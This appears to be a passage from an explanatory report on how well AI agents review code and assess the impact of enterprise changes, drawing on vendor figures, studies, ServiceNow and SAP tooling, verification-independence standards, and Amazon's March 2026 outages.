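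The request and the server's code each look reasonable alone. To catch the error, a reviewer needed to read them together or run one against the other with realistic data. The change, which was part of the effort to make Cloudflare's network safer, had passed code review and initial testing, but both focused on the steps a customer would take, not on a program acting by itself. Engineers merged the code on 5 February, more than a month before the period covered by the AI reviewers' published figures, and Tuber and Trumic don't mention an AI review.

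### Comments that developers accept

Anthropic's review product is slower and more expensive than Cloudflare's. A team of agents looks for bugs in parallel, tries to verify each one, and ranks them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. The system never approves a change itself and leaves that decision to a person.

Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests (another name for merge requests) with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This suggests few obvious false alarms, although the figure doesn't count any wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking.

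Developers outside the companies that build these tools seem less impressed. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial agent, in 239 GitHub repositories. Developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Developers may reject a correct suggestion because it isn't worth the effort, so neither study's rejection rate is an error rate.

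Developers may also accept a comment without fixing the problem it raises. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion, and confirming that the problem is gone. It mentions a deployment at the company Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were marked as resolved. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the underlying problems developers fixed.

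### Harmful changes that reviewers miss

A reviewer can make good comments and still miss most bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced each of 174 known bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the pull request that introduced it. They had nine review systems examine those pull requests. Three language models judged whether any comment identified the known bug and whether each comment was useful.

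Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers, not decide what to merge. Newer models may do better. But the researchers removed bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the change itself, so the test excludes faults like Cloudflare's permissions change.

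Replaying past incidents gives a more realistic test. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that contributed to its own incidents and had OpenAI's Codex agent (unrelated to Cloudflare's rules) review them. The engineers responsible for each incident then judged whether the feedback would have made a difference. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that they thought it would have in more than ten cases, about 22% of the incidents, which implies around 50 in total.

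Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so the agent could have added something that the existing process lacked. Some of its comments warned about parts of the system that the diff didn't touch. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have at the time. The replay also contained no harmless changes, so it doesn't show how many false alarms developers would have had to read to get those warnings.

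Anthropic similarly analyzed past incidents on its website claude.ai. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. This result and Datadog's come from companies with an interest in the tools, and in both cases the reviewer would still have missed most of the harmful changes.

A bug at Anthropic shows how much a reviewer's access can matter. On 26 March 2026, the company changed its coding agent, Claude Code. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the agent was meant to discard the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the company's account (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic says the change had passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use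 by its own staff. Finding the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic then ran its review system again on the pull requests responsible, with access to the other repositories needed to understand them. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its reviewers access to additional repositories. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without them, so we can't separate the benefit of the extra code from that of the newer model in this single case. A fuller test would run both models with and without the extra repositories, on a mix of harmful and harmless changes. Cloudflare could do the same with the changes behind its own outages to measure how often its reviewers miss harmful changes, which its published figures don't include.

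## Impact assessment in ServiceNow and SAP systems

Many changes in a large company never reach a code reviewer. Replacing a server, editing a tax setting or giving a department access to a database may involve no new code. Companies usually control such changes through a formal approval process. One step is working out what else a change will affect, and vendors now offer AI agents for it.

### How a large company approves a change

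Anyone who wants to make a change fills in a change request describing the change, the reason for it, and the systems it touches. To see what depends on those systems, the company keeps an inventory called a *configuration management database*, which is a dependency graph for the whole company. It lists servers, programs and databases, known as *configuration items*, and the links between them, such as which program runs on which server.

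Someone then uses the request and the inventory to assess the impact. Managers approve the change, reject it or ask for more testing. If they approve it, a team releases it at an agreed time, with a rollback plan to restore the previous state if something breaks.

The later steps rely on the impact assessment. If it leaves out the billing program, nobody asks the billing team for approval, the testers don't run a billing job, and the rollback plan may not cover invoices that have already gone out.

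Many large organisations run this process on software from ServiceNow, which has agents for much of the paperwork. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection Generate change request plans agentic workflow* lists agents that draft the implementation, test and rollback plans with the user, one that proposes a justification for the change, and one that analyses the change's risk and impact.

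### ServiceNow's impact agent

ServiceNow's *Analyze potential impact AI agent* (2026) describes a more specialised agent, which works in six steps:

1. It checks that everything it needs is in place.
2. It extracts the affected servers from the change request.
3. It matches those servers to "suggested services". A service is something the company uses, such as online ordering, and may run on several servers.
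4. It retrieves a combined list of the affected servers and services.
5. It analyses the impact on each service, including cascading effects.
6. It writes a summary into the request's work notes, where approvers can read it.

None of these steps runs the change or tests a program. Someone also has to start the agent manually unless an administrator adds an automatic trigger.

In an earlier description, ServiceNow's *Analyze potential impact agentic workflow* (2025), the agent took up to ten servers from the request and displayed at most ten servers and three services. If a change affected 12 services, the list would leave out at least nine of them, however good the analysis was. The 2026 description doesn't mention these limits, so ServiceNow may have removed them.

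The 2025 document also includes a sample result for BIRD, a program that directs network traffic between machines in a cluster. According to the result, BIRD's failure on one machine could disrupt connections on three others. This would help an approver if the change involved restarting that machine. But many changes leave every program running and alter only the data those programs send. Cloudflare's database, for example, kept working after the permissions change but returned more rows.

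### Named servers and recorded links

The agent starts with the servers listed in the request. If an affected server isn't listed, the agent can reach it only through a link from a listed server. This is a particular problem when the worker agent that plans the change also fills in the request, because it then decides where the check begins.

The result also depends on the links, not all of which have to be entered by hand. ServiceNow's mapping software proposes services based on the programs running on each server, and a language model names and describes them. This may reveal a service that nobody had recorded. But the impact analysis, as ServiceNow describes it, covers how servers connect, not which data each program uses.

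Settings can also affect which impacted services ServiceNow finds. ServiceNow's *Associated CIs on a change request* explains that users add the affected items to a request and then run a function called Refresh Impacted Services to fill in the impacted services. According to ServiceNow's *Refresh impacted services properties*, the function looks up every affected item if a certain setting is on, but only the main one if it is off, even though the request lists the others.

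Suppose a request names a database server as its main item and four other servers as affected. The function returns only services linked to the database server when the setting is off. When the setting is on, it searches for all five servers in a table of simplified links. However, the ServiceNow forum post *Use of Application Service table* warns that an item may not appear in that table. An approver who sees a short list can't tell whether the change affects few services or the lookup missed some.

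### Changes in an SAP landscape

Companies use software from the German firm SAP for purchasing, accounting, payroll and much else. A company's SAP *landscape* usually includes separate systems for development, testing and live use, plus the other systems that these exchange data with. Changes move from one SAP system to the next in packages called *transports*. Companies adapt the software with their own settings and code written in ABAP, SAP's programming language.

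As a result, one small change can cause several kinds of failure. Suppose a company adds a country code to its customer numbers, so that 40017562 becomes DE40017562. The table lists some possible effects.

| Part of the landscape | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Custom code | A report keeps only the first eight characters, so DE40017562 and DE40017563 both become DE400175 |
| Configuration | A discount for customers 40000000 to 49999999 stops applying |
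| Authorisations | A clerk with access to that range of numbers can no longer open those customers' records |
| Data formats | Every later column in a fixed-width file moves two characters to the right |
| Outside systems | A parcel carrier accepts only digits and rejects the company's orders |

The clerk and the carrier would probably complain quickly, but the report and the discount might keep producing wrong figures for months because neither necessarily causes an error message.

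A change can also affect AI agents. An article on the website of ASUG, a user group for SAP customers, describes agents as both producers of changes and consumers of them, meaning that an agent's work can depend on something that changed. If a transport accidentally alters a price, a human buyer might notice after a few orders, while a purchasing agent could process hundreds at the wrong price. An inventory that lists SAP programs but not the agents that use them would miss this impact.

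A producer writes code, tests or settings for others to use. The article describes a third role, the *executor*, which activates or deploys a change itself. It recommends stronger controls for executors, including a check of the agent's identity, an approved scope, and a separation of duties. These controls matter for impact assessment because a person can examine a producer's draft before it takes effect, but may not have time to examine an executor's change.

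The article is sponsored content from Rev-Trac, which sells software for controlling SAP changes, and it gives no figures for how often these failures happen. Its purchasing example does show why an investigator would need more than the agent's log. The log records the order, but the change that caused the wrong price, made perhaps two days earlier, is in the SAP system's change history.

### Vendors' figures and missed impacts

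SAP offers an AI-based tool for impact assessment, made by the software-testing company Tricentis. It compares a customer's current system with a proposed update, and SAP claims it automatically detects the areas most at risk so testers can concentrate on them.

SAP's figures are financial. It cites a study in which the research firm IDC credits Tricentis's SAP testing products with a 576% return on investment and average benefits of $5.33 million a year. These figures cover more than the impact tool, and they don't show how often it misses an affected process. A company could save money by running fewer tests even if the tool missed some of these processes. ServiceNow's descriptions of its impact agent don't include an accuracy figure either.

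Approvers need to know what share of the affected systems an assessment misses. A company could estimate this by replaying past incidents, as Datadog did to test a code reviewer, along with some harmless changes. For each incident, it would restore the inventory to its state at the time, run the agent on the original request, and count how many of the damaged systems the agent listed. The estimate would probably be too favourable, because incident records leave out damage that went unnoticed.

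A tool that uses only the request and the recorded links can't avoid some errors, because the recorded links are incomplete. A tool that also observes running systems could do better, but a financial return doesn't show how much better. There is reason to ask for strong evidence, because katIA still missed about two-thirds of the impacted code in the tests on single codebases, where dependencies are easier to find.

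### What independent validation requires

Engineers had rules for independent checking long before AI agents existed. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' association of that name, covers the verification and validation of systems, software and hardware. IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August 2025. The standard divides independence into three parts, which National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from an early-1990s review of the Space Shuttle's software, explains in detail:

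- *Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it separately, because a fault in the tool could hide faults in the software.
- *Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. They report to the developers and to management at the same time.
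- *Financial independence* means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so nobody can cut a check short by moving the money elsewhere.

The US space agency NASA applies all three. *SWE-141* says that NASA funds and manages its independent checks separately from the projects being checked. *IVV 09-1* (2023) requires reviewers to verify that a proposed change doesn't harm other requirements "directly or indirectly". They must also document their understanding of the whole system and its operating environment, keep it up to date, and use it as their reference throughout the project.

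A company could apply the same tests to a judge agent. Technical independence would require the judge to have its own way of finding dependencies. Managerial independence would require that the team making the change couldn't decide which servers the judge examines, and financial independence that the team couldn't limit the judge's computing budget. A judge that starts from the servers named in the request has little technical or managerial independence, even if it runs on another company's model.

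Independence can also slow checking. The National Academies chapter reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. Checkers who sit with the developers and share their checklists report quickly, but they risk approving the group's mistakes without realising it.

### Two agents and one inventory

Suppose a worker agent plans the new customer-number format. The inventory links six programs to the customer database, so the worker updates all six and lists them in the change request. A judge agent then queries the inventory, finds the same six programs and confirms that the assessment is complete.

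But the inventory leaves out two other users of the numbers, which both agents missed for the same reason. An accountant calculates rebates at the end of each month from an exported file, and a debt-collection agency receives a weekly file and accepts only digits.

The judge's check has some value, because if the worker had left out one of the six recorded programs, the judge would have caught it. To see how much, suppose the company makes 100 similar changes, and the inventory lacks an affected system in 20 of them. The worker overlooks a recorded system in 5% of the other 80, or four changes. Without a judge, 24 of the 100 assessments are incomplete.

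If the judge catches 95% of the worker's oversights, it corrects 3.8 of those four assessments on average. That leaves 20.2 assessments incomplete, compared with 20 for a perfect judge. Using a different vendor's model might reduce the errors that the two agents share in reading the inventory, but it wouldn't add the missing systems to it.

Now suppose the company replaces the judge with a search of its network traffic, which finds the missing systems in half of the 20 changes with an incomplete inventory. At most 14 assessments are incomplete, even if the search corrects none of the worker's oversights. With both the judge and the search, about 10 are incomplete. These rates are invented, but new evidence will help more than a second reading whenever gaps in the inventory cause more errors than misreading it does.

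In the request, approvers would see two matching lists, but the second confirms only that the worker copied the inventory correctly.

### Evidence from outside the inventory

*Production traffic* is the activity of the live systems. The customer database's logs could reveal the accountant's export if they cover the end of a month. Records of outgoing files could reveal that the debt-collection agency receives them. Neither would show whether the recipient can handle customer numbers that contain letters.

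The team can answer that for systems inside the company by using a realistic test copy. They convert the numbers in a copy of the live data, run the daily and monthly jobs, and compare the results with the originals. The copy should include the oldest and strangest customer records as well as typical ones. It won't include the debt-collection agency's system, so the team has to send the agency a test file.

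Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an opinion article by an employee who helps customers modernise old software, ranks such checks by how much they prove. Checking that the code compiles is the bare minimum. Comparing results on realistic data provides much stronger evidence, and running the old and new versions side by side on copied live traffic is stronger still. Even then, the test shows only that the new version handles today's workload, which may not include month-end rebates, for example.

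The company could stage the release by giving the new numbers to a few customers and waiting for the weekly and monthly jobs to run before converting the rest. This would limit the damage from any system that everybody had missed. Rolling back would be harder than with most code changes, because restoring the database wouldn't remove the new numbers from printed invoices or the agency's records. The company could prepare by keeping a table that matches old numbers to new ones.

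The people responsible for dependent systems may know about uses that leave little trace, such as the accountant's spreadsheet, but the company has to know whom to ask. If it asks only the owners of the six programs in the inventory, it repeats the original mistake, so it should also ask departments that the inventory doesn't list.

It also helps to ask a specific question. In the Microsoft article, an agent took five minutes to write more than 2,500 words of documentation about one program module. The experts who received it skimmed the beginning and replied that it looked good. The author recommends having experts confirm or correct each business rule separately. For an impact assessment, "Does your system accept letters in a customer number?" would probably get a more useful answer than "Do you approve this impact assessment?"

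Agents could do much of this work, including searching the logs, running the test copy and drafting questions for owners. The judge in the example could have found the accountant's export itself if it had been able to read the database's logs.

### Amazon's retail outages

At least one AI tool has relied on outdated company records and given wrong advice that contributed to an outage. Amazon's shopping site and app failed several times in early March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that during one of these failures, more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking service Downdetector. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed a code deployment.

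The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* takes its figures largely from the news site Business Insider. A failure on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors, and an internal review named Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as a main contributor. On 5 March, after someone deployed a change without approval, US orders fell by 99% and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. The newspaper dates a nearly six-hour outage to 2 March, while Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, dates a six-hour outage to 5 March.

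AI's share of the blame is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon had prepared for a meeting on 10 March. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but this reference was deleted before the meeting. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

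Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause unrelated to AI and blames its systems for letting one user's error spread too far. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims.

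Parts of these accounts are compatible. An "AI-assisted change" could include one in which an engineer asked an AI tool for advice and then wrote all the code. The deleted reference also covered several months, while Amazon's count covers recent outages within a week. But Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to reconcile with its own description. An engineer trusted the tool's advice, which was based on an outdated page, even if better safeguards would have contained the result.

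A second agent with access to the same wiki might well have confirmed the advice. Checking the advice against the live system would have been a more independent test. If the report about 5 March is right, an impact assessment might not have helped that day, because the change bypassed approval. Preventing such a bypass requires release software that blocks unapproved changes.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. The Indian Express reports that engineers now need two people to review their work before making a code change, and that Amazon told the owners of 335 important systems to audit their organisations' changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the two-person rule applies to all engineers, whatever tools they use. Treadwell also promised "both deterministic and agentic safeguards", which suggests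 Amazon plans to use fixed checks and AI agents to help prevent further outages.
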